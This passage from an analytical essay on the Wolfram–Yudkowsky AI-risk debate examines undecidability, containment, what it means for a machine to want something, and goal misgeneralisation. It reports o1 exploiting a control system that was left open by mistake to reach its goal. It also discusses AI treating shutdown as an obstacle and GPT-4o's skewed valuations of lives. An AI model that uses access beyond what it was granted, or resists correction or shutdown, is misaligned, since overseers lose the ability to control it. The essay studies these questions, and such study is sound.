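4. The checker's answer therefore settles whether T halts on I. Turing proved that no program can settle this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

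To apply this to AI, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that at least one of the things it could do would harm people.

Rice's theorem, named after the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice, generalises the result. Take any property that concerns what a program computes, as opposed to how someone wrote it, and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof uses the same trick. Suppose a program that never produces any output lacks the property, and some program Q has it. For any T and I, build a program that runs T on I first and then does whatever Q would do with its own input. If T halts, the new program computes exactly what Q computes and has the property. If T never halts, the new program never gets as far as Q and lacks it. A checker for the property would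 again solve the halting problem. (If the silent program has the property, run the argument on the opposite property.)

Alfonseca and colleagues note, for example, that no general procedure can determine whether a program accepts exactly one input, as a password checker should, or whether two programs halt on the same inputs. They add that no general procedure can determine whether a machine is superintelligent, so people might not know when one had arrived.

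The mathematics here is sound, but I wouldn't infer from it that people can't contain a particular AI. The checker in the proof must give the right answer for every program, while a developer has only one system to check, or a few. Alfonseca and colleagues compare the difficulty of their problem to that of finding "busy beavers", the small Turing machines that write the most symbols before they halt. That problem is undecidable in general, and in 2016 they counted about 40 five-state machines for which nobody had proved whether they halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case completely, with a computer-checked proof. Large AI systems are vastly bigger than five-state machines, so this shows that success on particular systems is possible, but not that it will be practical for large AIs.

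Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment strictly. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run the rest of the time. Without the second requirement, one could simply search for a proof that a program is harmless and refuse to run it if none is found within a day. With a correct definition of harm and a sound method of proof, this would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block many harmless programs, and perhaps every useful one. This is the same trade-off between safety and computing power that Wolfram describes, and the theorem doesn't show how severe it is for the systems people want to build.

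Real computers also have finite memory, while Turing's proof needs a machine with unlimited memory. A closed machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must repeat a state and then loop forever. In principle, you can therefore always find out whether it halts, but 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Checking is far too slow in general, though some methods could still be fast in special cases.

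*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes both situations, drawing on a result that Agarwal published the same year. For systems that can run any program, it is undecidable whether a non-trivial alignment property holds over all inputs. For feed-forward networks, in which data passes through once and stops, the problem is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every such network would also yield fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. According to the paper, neither result makes every restricted system or every property hard to verify. A language model computes each piece of its output in one pass of this kind, so for a single pass the obstacle is computing time. Undecidability arises when developers run the model in a loop and give it unlimited memory.

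### From undecidable to unattainable

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), they argue that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable, as they had in a preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025). They combine Turing's result with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which holds that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They reason that an AI general enough to rival people would have to be expressive enough for these theorems to apply, and would therefore behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. A second system built to control it would face the same limits.

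They recommend making use of misalignment. They want many competing AIs with partly overlapping goals, instead of one that everyone hopes is aligned, so that the AIs closest to human interests can keep the others from dominating. To explore this, they ran ten debates on ethical questions among language models, once with proprietary models and a human provocateur, and once with open models, some of them instructed to be contrarian. Across 1,029 comments, the proprietary models mostly held their positions, while the open ones changed their opinions far more often and covered more distinct ideas.

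I think the argument goes wrong when it infers "misaligned" from "undecidable". A system can be capable of any computation and still never do a particular thing. With the legal-move filter around it, a computer that can run any program will never get an illegal move onto the board, even though nobody can decide in general whether it will ever produce another move. If perfect alignment means that a single procedure can certify every possible AI, Rice's theorem rules it out. If it means that some particular AI never does what its makers would forbid, undecidability makes it harder to verify but doesn't rule it out.

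The proposed remedy, a population of AIs, is also a computing system, so if undecidability prevents anyone from guaranteeing that a single AI will behave, it also prevents anyone from guaranteeing that the population will stay in balance. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues claim only "soft controllability" for it, which is fair. The debates provide little evidence about whether the balance would hold, because they measure how easily models change their stated opinions, and no AI in them was trying to gain power while others tried to stop it.

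### Building from proven parts

Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary programs, but developers can choose to write only programs that come with a proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. But if you start with a finite set of operations that you have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, every system you build is aligned, and you can build infinitely many. They therefore argue that developers should build alignment into the architecture rather than try to impose it afterwards on an arbitrary model.

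A small example shows why this can work even when the result is unpredictable. Suppose a motor has a speed setting between 0 and 1, and your program may use only three operations on numbers in that range: average two numbers, multiply two numbers, or subtract a number from 1. Each gives a result between 0 and 1. If you chain together a billion of these operations in any order, the speed won't be above 1, even though you may have no idea what it will be.

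Melo and colleagues also want a halting constraint, which requires the model to always reach a final state after a finite number of steps. This rules out the endless runs that make the halting problem hard, but it isn't enough by itself. For any program T, consider a second program that takes a number n, runs T for n steps, and outputs 1 if T has finished by then and 0 if it hasn't. This second program always halts, but deciding whether it outputs 1 for some n means deciding whether T halts, which is the halting problem again. The constraint therefore has to be combined with the proven parts or with a limit on the inputs. Halting also doesn't undo what a system has already done, so an AI that designed a dangerous virus in an hour and then switched itself off would still meet the constraint.

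Alfonseca and colleagues had already objected to this general strategy. They note that engineers do verify programs, for example in train scheduling, but only when they tightly restrict both the programs and the inputs. A superintelligent machine would take in the state of the world through powerful sensors, and people would want to use it on problems such as epidemics and climate change, where such restrictions would make it useless. This is an engineering claim, not a theorem, so someone could still refute it by building a counterexample.

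For now, though, the objection is serious. In the motor example, "never above 1" is a property of a number. A similar proof about harm would need a precise definition of harm, which Melo and colleagues leave to a "judge function" that captures human values. Writing that function is the part of alignment that nobody knows how to do. The proof would also need small operations that can each be called harmless, but the operations inside a neural network are multiplications and additions, which are neither harmful nor harmless. And developers find a network's weights by gradient descent, without a proof at any stage, so adopting this approach would mean giving up the method behind today's most capable systems or finding a way to attach proofs to it.

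### Is unpredictability a reason for calm?

The best argument for calm is that people have never been able to predict nature in detail or verify that it is safe, yet they live in it anyway. This fits Wolfram's remark that he already regards the universe as smarter than he is. Engineers design a sea wall by looking at past floods and adding a margin, without knowing which storms will hit it over the next century. If advanced AI turns out to be like weather, as Wolfram expects, people could adapt to it the same way. Irreducibility even helps a little, because it means no AI could work out a perfect plan in advance. An AI would have to learn by trying things, and some of its failures would be small enough to serve as warnings.

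One objection to the sea wall comparison is that a capable AI could search for weak points, which the sea can't do. Suppose a defence has one weak point in a thousand places. A force that strikes at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it each time, while an opponent that can examine every place will go to the weak one. Strong chess engines beat people in much this way, through small weaknesses that a random opponent would almost never exploit. The sea wall's builders also have flood records, but nobody has records of AI systems more capable than their makers. Tests before release cover only some of the situations such a system will meet, and irreducibility means that no general method can predict what it will do in the rest. If one of the untested situations leads to a disaster that people can't recover from, they won't be able to improve their defences afterwards, the way builders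 can raise a sea wall after a flood.

One of Wolfram's remarks can support either side. According to a liveblog quoted in *AI 90 the wall*, he said that if you let computation do what it does, most of the results will be things humans don't care about, just as in nature. This could be reassuring, since many natural processes don't concern us and do us no harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the roundup and had not listened to the episode, took it the other way. He thought Wolfram had given the right answer to the common demand that people who worry about extinction describe exactly how it would happen. If most of what computation produces doesn't accommodate human concerns, you can expect trouble without knowing what form it will take.

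The unpredictability that comes from irreducibility doesn't by itself imply that an AI will probably be fine, or that it will probably kill us. I find the alarmed reading somewhat stronger, because limits on foresight are a bigger problem for people than for the AI. An AI that can adjust its actions as it goes may get by without good predictions, but people need to know something about it before they decide whether to switch it on. This assumes, however, that the AI is pursuing a goal, as a chess engine does. Flood records and sea walls are the right model only if the AI is more like the weather.

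## Water running downhill: what it means for a machine to want something

The rules of chess determine what a chess engine is trying to do, but outside chess someone has to explain what it means for a machine to try to do anything. Wolfram pressed Yudkowsky for that explanation. Four chapters of the episode, about 35 minutes in all, are about motivation, agency, purpose and goal-directed behaviour. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's episode description, Wolfram asked whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears.

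Zvi Mowshowitz, relaying a listener's liveblog, mentions that Wolfram asked what it means for X to want Y and whether water wants to fall down. Another listener recalled that Wolfram got stuck on what "wanting" is and whether the word is anthropomorphic before he moved on to more abstract talk of steering towards goals.

The question about water running downhill is difficult for Yudkowsky. If wanting means predictably ending up somewhere, then rivers want to reach the sea, yet nobody worries about what rivers want. Defining it as feeling desire leaves no known way to check whether a machine wants anything. Yudkowsky needs a meaning of "want" that excludes rivers, doesn't depend on feelings, and still gives people a reason to worry about machines.

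Listeners recorded Wolfram's questions in more detail than Yudkowsky's answers. Yudkowsky did write afterwards that he had been glad to explain "the exact epistemic meaning of saying that X is trying for goal Y", where "epistemic" means relating to knowledge. On this approach, saying that a machine is trying for something is a claim about what you can expect it to do, and you can test that claim without knowing whether the machine feels anything.

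### A hollow and a ridge

Water and a machine with a goal behave differently when something is in the way. On a small map, for example, a spring is at height 5, a hollow at height 2, a pass at height 4, a ridge at height 7 and the sea at height 0.

| Road | Length |
|---|---|
| Spring to hollow | 1 km |
| Hollow to pass | 1 km |
| Pass to sea | 1 km |
| Spring to ridge | 2 km |
| Ridge to sea | 3 km |

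A trickle of water follows a local rule. It moves to the lowest neighbouring place and stops if every neighbour is higher. The water runs from the spring into the hollow and stays there, because the hollow's two neighbours, the spring and the pass, are both higher.

A route finder, like the one in a car, works differently. Edsger Dijkstra published the classic method in 1959. The program records the shortest distance it has found so far from the start to each place. It repeatedly takes the unchecked place nearest the start and checks whether going through it shortens the route to any of its neighbours. Here it finds a 3 km route to the sea through the hollow and the pass, and a 5 km route over the ridge. It picks the shorter one, although that means climbing out of the hollow.

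Now suppose a landslide closes the road from the pass to the sea. The water flows as it did before. The route finder sends the car over the ridge once somebody updates its map, so its first instruction changes from "go down" to "go up". Nothing near the spring has changed, but the program responds to a closure 2 km away because the closure affects how the car can reach its destination.

Real water is a little more capable than this. If the spring keeps flowing, the hollow becomes a lake that rises until it spills over the lowest point of its rim. So a river can get past some obstacles, but only in this one way and only with enough water. A thermostat can get past a few obstacles too. It will turn up the heating if you open a window, but if you unplug the heater, it keeps sending the same signal. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, which depend on the range of obstacles a system can get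 past.

William James drew the same contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if you cover the magnet with a card, they press against the card and never go round it. Romeo wants Juliet, and if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way. James concluded that the filings follow a fixed path, which may or may not reach the magnet, while the lover has a fixed goal and can vary his path without limit to reach it.

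James went further than Yudkowsky needs to when he took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind. A route finder already does a little of this, and few people would say it has a mind. You can accept James's observation about paths and ends without deciding what it implies about minds.

### Purpose and mechanism

The longest of the four chapters is about explaining an AI's behaviour by its purposes or by its mechanism. For example, you can explain a driver's left turn by saying she wanted to get to the airport, or by tracing the nerve signals to the muscles in her arms.

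Many events in physics can be explained either by a purpose or by a mechanism. When light passes from air into water, it bends, and in the simple case its path is the quickest one between its two endpoints. You can describe the light as aiming for the quickest route, but the ordinary theory of waves predicts the same bend without mentioning a destination. If you can describe even a ray of light by a purpose, then being able to describe an AI that way seems to prove very little.

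The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who spent much of his career on this problem, distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics and the thing's physical state. From the design stance, you assume it will work as its designer intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. Dennett's early example was a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move by following the electrons, but a good player can often predict it by working out the best move.

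Dennett saw that this could count everything as wanting something. You could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world, believes it is already there, and therefore keeps still. He answered that this story doesn't help you predict what the lectern will do, because you already knew it would keep still. But assuming that the chess computer wants to win does help you predict its moves.

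This is a fair reply to Wolfram's point about water. "The water wants to reach the sea" predicts wrongly if there is a hollow on the way, and "the water wants to go down" adds nothing to the rule that water moves to the lowest neighbouring place. Talk of wanting also fails for light, which doesn't take the quickest way round a black card placed in front of a lamp.

Dennett also explained why a complete mechanistic account doesn't make purposes redundant. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order for shares. They would still miss something if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order with many other movements. Likewise, the electrical signals inside the car's route finder explain why it said "turn left", but they don't by themselves make it obvious that it would have found another road if this one had been shut.

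The charge of anthropomorphism depends on what people infer from the word "want". You can check the claim that a chess engine wants to win and will therefore defend its queen. The claim that it wants to win and will therefore be ashamed of losing assumes a human emotion for which there is no evidence. Yudkowsky's argument uses only inferences you can check, though that doesn't establish that the checks would support him for actual AI systems.

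### The blender that goes to the pantry

Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author, defined wanting a year before the podcast. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, posted as So8res (2023), he counts an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about the AI's inner states.

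He illustrates this with Yudkowsky's example of a blender. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But suppose you filled it with oranges and it spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. You would start to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

Some people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and asked when the pessimists would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the lack of wanting and the weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. Long tasks in the real world involve repeated surprises. A system that turned to something new at each surprise would never finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to its target. He thought this connection was almost a tautology, and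 added that the target need not be the one the system's makers trained it for.

Wolfram's irreducibility unexpectedly gives Soares's argument some support. If the world has no shortcuts, a system has to keep revising its plan as it goes, as a chess engine does after each of its opponent's moves. Soares makes the same comparison in comments that others quoted under the post. A system that keeps revising its plan successfully for months will look a lot like something that wants a result.

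A little quantitative evidence supports the link. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tests whether simple abilities such as persistence and adaptability underlie good performance on long tasks. It compares models' scores on small artificial tests built to measure these abilities with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. The results are preliminary, and high correlations between tests of ability are common because better models tend to do better at nearly everything. A test of adaptability also measures whether a model can change course, which isn't quite the same as whether it keeps pursuing the same thing.

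In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument for general readers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The chapter "Learning to Want" argues that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to act as if it wanted things, because succeeding at them requires acting that way. One of the chapter's examples comes from OpenAI's 2024 tests of its o1 model. The testers asked o1 to break into a program on another machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. By mistake, the target program had never started, so the task was impossible as designed. o1 scanned the network, found a control system the testers had accidentally left open, and used it to start a new copy of the target with an instruction to print the secret.

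In James's terms, o1 is much closer to Romeo than to the filings. It met an obstacle that nobody had planned and found a way round it that nobody had suggested. It also illustrates what Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, calls a duality in a later review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. When an AI doesn't try hard to reach long-term goals by itself, that relieves people who fear AI and disappoints people who want to sell AI that can run a company. To the extent that developers fix this shortcoming, they also remove the reason for relief.

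But o1 wanted the secret because somebody had asked for it. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, made this objection to Soares's post in 2023, and it applies to the book chapter as well. A language model asked for X will suggest ways to get X and adapt them to obstacles, and it will do the same for Y if you ask for Y. If that counts as wanting, Christiano argued, you can control what the AI wants by changing the prompt, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what it wants. He thought Soares was switching between two meanings of "want."

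### Measuring it in bits

Definitions like Soares's are informal, and several researchers have tried to make them exact. Yudkowsky made an early attempt in a 2008 essay on measuring optimisation power. List all the outcomes that could have happened and rank them from best to worst by the goal in question. Then find what fraction of them are at least as good as the one that did happen:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

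If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system gets the best one, the fraction is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the fraction.

In a landscape with 1,024 spots ranked from lowest to highest, a machine that finds its way to the lowest spot scores 10 bits by this measure. Water that gets stuck in a hollow at the 64th lowest spot scores −log₂(64/1,024), or 4 bits. Those scores seem right, but water in a smooth bowl also runs to the lowest spot and scores 10 bits. The measure records only how good the result was, not what would have happened with a ridge in the way.

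The number of bits also depends on where the ranking comes from. A stone lying on spot 700 gets 10 bits if you decide afterwards that spot 700 is the best place. You can prevent this by fixing the ranking before you look, and you can deal with the bowl by averaging over many landscapes, most of them with hollows. But then you are telling water from a route finder mostly by varying the landscape.

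### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares on an icy floor, with cheese to one side. The mouse steps left or right and may slip the other way. If you move the cheese to the other side, a mouse that knows about it will step the other way. It should also switch direction if you make the floor so slippery that a step to the right usually ends on the left.

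To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. The step affects the position, and the position affects whether the mouse gets cheese. They then add a second layer for the rules behind these things: how slippery the floor is, where the cheese tends to be, and how the mouse chooses. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and sees which others change in response. If the mouse's rule for choosing changes in response to changes in what its steps lead to, the mouse is an agent.

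Water fails this test because the water in the hollow behaves the same even if you remove the sea from the far side of the pass or put a waterfall there. The route finder passes, at least within its map.

A printed book of chess openings recommends excellent moves, but if the rules of chess changed tomorrow, it would go on recommending the old ones. Its author would have written a different book under different rules, so the book and its author together pass a test that the book alone fails. A neural network with fixed weights could be like the book, with gradient descent as the author. Training would have produced a different network if different actions had led to success, but the finished network may not be able to adapt to something new. Testing this requires changing the situation after training and giving the network information about the change.

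### How well a goal predicts

Matt MacDermott and colleagues take a different approach, close to Dennett's, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They measure how much better you can predict a system's behaviour if you assume that it is pursuing a particular goal. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy means randomness. For any level of success at a goal, they consider the most random way of acting that still achieves that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the system except how well it pursues the goal.

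Suppose a machine comes to a junction where one road leads to its supposed goal and the other doesn't. With no idea about its goal, you would give each road a probability of ½. If you assume the goal, you predict the right road with probability

p = e^β / (e^β + 1)

where β says how reliably the machine pursues it. You choose the β that fits best. If the machine takes the right road 90 times in 100, the best fit is p = 0.9, and the average improvement over a coin toss is

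0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A machine that always takes the right road scores 1 bit, and one that takes it half the time scores 0. If both roads lead to the goal, the assumption doesn't help you predict the choice, so the score is also 0, as it should be for a goal that the machine's choice can't affect.

On this measure, the water from the spring scores poorly for the goal of reaching the sea once the map has enough hollows, but it scores perfectly for the goal of being lower after the next step. So a strict answer to Wolfram's question would be that water does "want" to fall, in a very weak sense, but its goal is never further than the next step down. Conceding this seems harmless to Yudkowsky's argument, because the goals in that argument are results far away in time and space, with many obstacles in between, and you can restrict the measure to goals of that kind.

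The measure only describes behaviour in the situations you look at. A machine that has memorised the right turn at every junction gets the same score as one that works out the route, unless you test them with a road closed.

### Do language models try?

Tom Everitt, one of MacDermott's co-authors, and colleagues later tested language models in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). A model can fail such a test because it lacks the ability to do the task or because it doesn't fully use the abilities it has. Everitt and colleagues count only the second kind of failure as a lack of goal-directedness.

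They therefore test the parts of a task separately and work out how well a model could do on the whole task if it used all the abilities it had shown. Their tasks involve gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan, and the last of the four main tasks combines these. In outline, the score is

(actual result − result of acting at random) ÷ (result it was capable of − result of acting at random)

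Suppose random action would earn 20 points and the model should earn 80 given its abilities, but it actually earns 50. Its goal-directedness score is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.5. A weaker model that earns 40 points, the most its abilities allow, scores 1, so it is more goal-directed even though it is worse at the task.

They evaluated models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models' scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something real about a model rather than a quirk of one task. Prompting the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

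The scores are from early 2025 and are out of date, since every company in the test has released stronger models. A more lasting limitation for Yudkowsky's argument is that the method measures only how fully a model pursues a goal that somebody gives it. The score doesn't show whether a low-scoring model is in effect lazy, distracted, or in principle pursuing something else, or whether a model with a perfect score is an ideal servant.

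*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the test with the landslide. The researchers change an agent's surroundings in controlled ways and see whether it still pursues its goal. The agent coped well with changes that left the task exactly as hard as before, as mirroring a maze would. It also coped with instrumental goals, which it had to reach on the way to something else. Making the task harder affected it, and so did things that looked like goals but had nothing to do with its task.

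That last result counts against strong wanting, at least in the agent they tested. Soares's definition requires a system not to chase every new and shiny thing, and this agent could be distracted. But its success with intermediate goals supports Soares, because water never flows uphill in order to get lower later. The researchers also use activation probes, small programs trained to read particular facts off a network's internal numbers, to test whether information about the goal is present inside the agent before and after it reasons. The probes are useful because an agent that always fails may lack the ability rather than the goal, and its behaviour alone may not show which.

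### Do they prefer?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and elsewhere investigated whether language models have preferences of their own. They wrote short descriptions of about 500 outcomes, gave models two at a time, and asked which the model preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, since models sometimes pick an option because it comes first.

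They then checked whether the answers fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that higher numbers go with preferred outcomes. As answers vary a bit, they treated each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

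Larger models fitted this pattern better and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles less than 1 per cent of the time. When asked open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

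If this is right, it is strong evidence against the view that language models have no goals beyond the prompt, since no developer asked for a preference between nationalities. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell give reasons for doubt in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which tested cultural values in language models. They found that the models' apparent values changed a lot with the format of the question, and that small choices of method, such as forcing a model to pick a side, could determine a study's result.

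A forced choice can turn near-indifference into what looks like a firm view. Imagine a model that regards two outcomes as equally good but, because of some accident of wording, picks the first 55 per cent of the time. Over many questions, this small bias produces a stable ranking. The exchange rate between lives is even more fragile. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such rates by assuming that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people:

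U(N) = a ln N + b

Suppose two nationalities have the same a and differ in b by a small amount d. The exchange rate between them is e^(d/a). If a model's answers depend little on the numbers in a question, a is small, and even a small d can produce a large exchange rate. With d = 0.23 and a = 0.1, the rate is about 10 to 1. So a rate like that could reflect a real and shocking valuation, or a slight bias in a model whose answers barely depend on how many people are involved.

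The growing coherence of the answers is harder to explain away, since pure noise wouldn't become more consistent as models got larger. But giving consistent answers doesn't amount to wanting something in the behavioural sense. A person can tell a pollster for years that she would like to live by the sea and never look at a house there. A preference counts as wanting only if it affects what the model does when it could bring the outcome about, especially when there are obstacles, and a questionnaire doesn't test this.

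### How much wanting the argument needs

Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on a machine feeling anything. If the blender's trip to the pantry will flood the kitchen, it will do so whether or not the blender has an inner life. To this extent, Wolfram's question about what wanting is has no bearing on the danger, though it would matter a great deal to whether we owed the blender anything.

The argument needs more than Soares's definition provides, and Christiano's objection shows what is missing. A route finder wants, in the behavioural sense, to get you to your destination, and it will find a way round every closed road on its map. But it won't resist if you change the destination or switch it off. One reason is that it has no representation of you operating the controls, so it can't plan around you as an obstacle.

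An AI that can manage a business or a research project has to predict what people will do and work out how to get their cooperation. It may also know that they can retrain it or shut it down. Soares ends his post with this case, writing that to a system that excels at getting round obstacles, the person who tries to shut it down is "just another wrench" in its plans. Whether a real system would treat people this way depends on whether it has a goal that it would keep if its instructions changed, or its goal is to follow its current instructions.

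In the discussion under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that arguments for AI risk depend on people's inability to notice and control what an AI wants. But he thought it clearer to leave that inability out of the definition of wanting and argue about it separately. He seems right that we should first ask whether a system keeps returning to a target, then who chose the target and whether they can change it. But leaving control out of the definition makes step 2 of Yudkowsky's argument much weaker by itself than it sounds, because o1 and even the route finder already satisfy it.

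Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, described how a system could pursue long-term results and still be fairly safe. In the language-model agents of 2023, engineers wrote the prompts and the loop that kept the model on its task, and anyone could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. In his example, a person trains an AI for a six-month project by rating each hour of its work on how well it seems to serve the project. The AI might care only about getting a good rating for the hour, much as a company can carry out a ten-year plan with employees who mainly want to please their managers.

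Greenblatt said this comfort would disappear if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful results and leave it to find out how to get them. Developers have since made much heavier use of that method. This weakens one of the best reasons from 2023 for thinking that current agents don't have hidden long-term goals, though it doesn't prove that they do.

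Even a stubborn long-term goal need not be fatal. In the review that described the duality, Byrnes pointed out that an AI could want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and could put integrity first whenever the two conflicted, as people often do. He also thought it possible in principle to design an AI's desires so that turning on its makers would never seem like a good idea to it, and noted that people could decide not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

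None of this requires defining wanting. You can give an agent a long task, let it learn halfway through that you are about to change its goal, and see whether it does anything to stop you. Water would pass this test every time, because it never tries to stop you. An agent that passed once wouldn't prove much, since an agent with the wrong goal and an accurate model of the world would also know when it was being tested.

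## A trained network: where unintended goals could come from

A car's route finder plans a route to whatever destination its user enters. Yudkowsky's argument, by contrast, depends on AI systems steering towards outcomes nobody chose, so for it to hold, training must be able to produce a goal that the designers never specified. By one listener's account, he and Wolfram came closest to agreeing on this point.

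*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion* says that Wolfram began to ask important questions after a frustrating hour. He suggested that small accidental quirks in a learned algorithm could lead to undesired behaviour later. In the same account, he generalised this, claiming that an AI will probably have at least one subgoal nobody intended, and then asked whether an arbitrary goal would be deadly. *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* says the two men had begun to understand each other by the fourth hour. The chapters on emergent goals and inner optimisers both start in that hour.

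### Wolfram's wall of found stones

Wolfram had already been thinking about accidental quirks when the episode came out. Less than three months earlier, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, he described what happened when he trained systems small enough to watch in full. He first trained an ordinary neural network with about 100 adjustable numbers to learn a simple function with a few jumps. He then limited each unit to input from at most two others, and the network could still learn the function. Finally, he removed the continuous weights.

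Wolfram ended up with a "rule array", which works like a cellular automaton except that each cell can follow either of two rules at each step. These choices of rule serve as the network's weights. To train the array, Wolfram's program flips one choice at random, runs the array, and keeps the flip unless the result is further from the target. In one task, the pattern that grows from a single black cell had to die out after exactly 50 steps.

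That task used rules 4 and 146, and you can solve it by hand. Rule 4 makes a cell black only if it was already black and both its neighbours were white, so a lone black cell stays where it is forever. Rule 146 turns a lone black cell white. You can therefore end the pattern at a chosen step by using rule 146 at the black cell's position at that step and rule 4 everywhere else.

Random flips normally miss this solution and instead reach the target through some complicated pattern that happens to last 50 steps. A different sequence of flips gives a different pattern. In a similar task with a target of 30 steps, one run took 1,705 flips, of which 780 contributed to the final array. Wolfram could see every cell but still found no mechanism to describe. When he built an array for rule 30 by ordinary engineering methods, he could follow how it worked, but it was considerably larger than the trained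 ones.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall. You can make bricks that you know will fit together, or you can fit together the stones lying around as best you can. If someone asks why the second wall has its pattern, the only answer is that those stones were there. In his view, training finds complicated behaviour that already exists among the possible programs and happens to do the job.

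A trained network can behave in unexpected ways on inputs nobody checked. Wolfram trained one array on starting rows with a single black cell and then ran it on every possible starting row. The most common result was an all-white row, which doesn't represent any answer. The next most common were the two answers the array had learned to give, 0 and 1, followed by a mixture of both. Small changes to a starting row could change the result, and he found no simple description of which changes would. He thought adding noise to the training examples would probably make the array much more robust.

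This is good evidence for accidental quirks, at least in tiny systems. Larger networks may be more orderly. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues worked out from the weights how part of an image-recognition network detects curves, then built a working version by hand. Wolfram's view allows for this, since he expects pockets of reducibility in trained networks too.

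But an all-white row isn't dangerous. Most of what Wolfram's array did on unfamiliar inputs was either useless or something it had learned to do. Yudkowsky's argument requires a network that stays competent in a new situation and uses that competence to pursue an unintended goal.

### Contraception

Yudkowsky's argument starts from evolution. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), a podcast transcript, he calls natural selection humanity's only competitor in "general optimization", by which he means narrowing the range of possible futures. Selection produced bees that build hives and beavers that build dams. It also produced humans, who can see both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure because they can learn things selection never programmed into them.

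Selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who want food, sex, affection and status, not as many copies of their genes as possible. For most of human history, those wants led to children reliably enough. Then people invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. Most people who use it know that sex can lead to pregnancy. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky concluded that training a system on even an exact and simple measure of success doesn't make it pursue that measure.

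*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a learner might pick up a stand-in for the real objective. The stand-in may be simpler to represent, and it may provide feedback more often. For example, an animal finds out within minutes whether it has eaten well, but how many grandchildren it will have isn't known for years. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a learner with limited experience often does better on the true objective if it trains on a stand-in. So until circumstances change, a drive that only correlates with the objective can be the best available way to reach it.

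Wolfram also likes the comparison with evolution. His method of random flips came from his model of biological evolution, and he thinks training and evolution are fundamentally very similar. But he takes evolution to show that selection produces mechanisms nobody can explain, while Yudkowsky argues that such a mechanism can have aims of its own.

### A search inside the network

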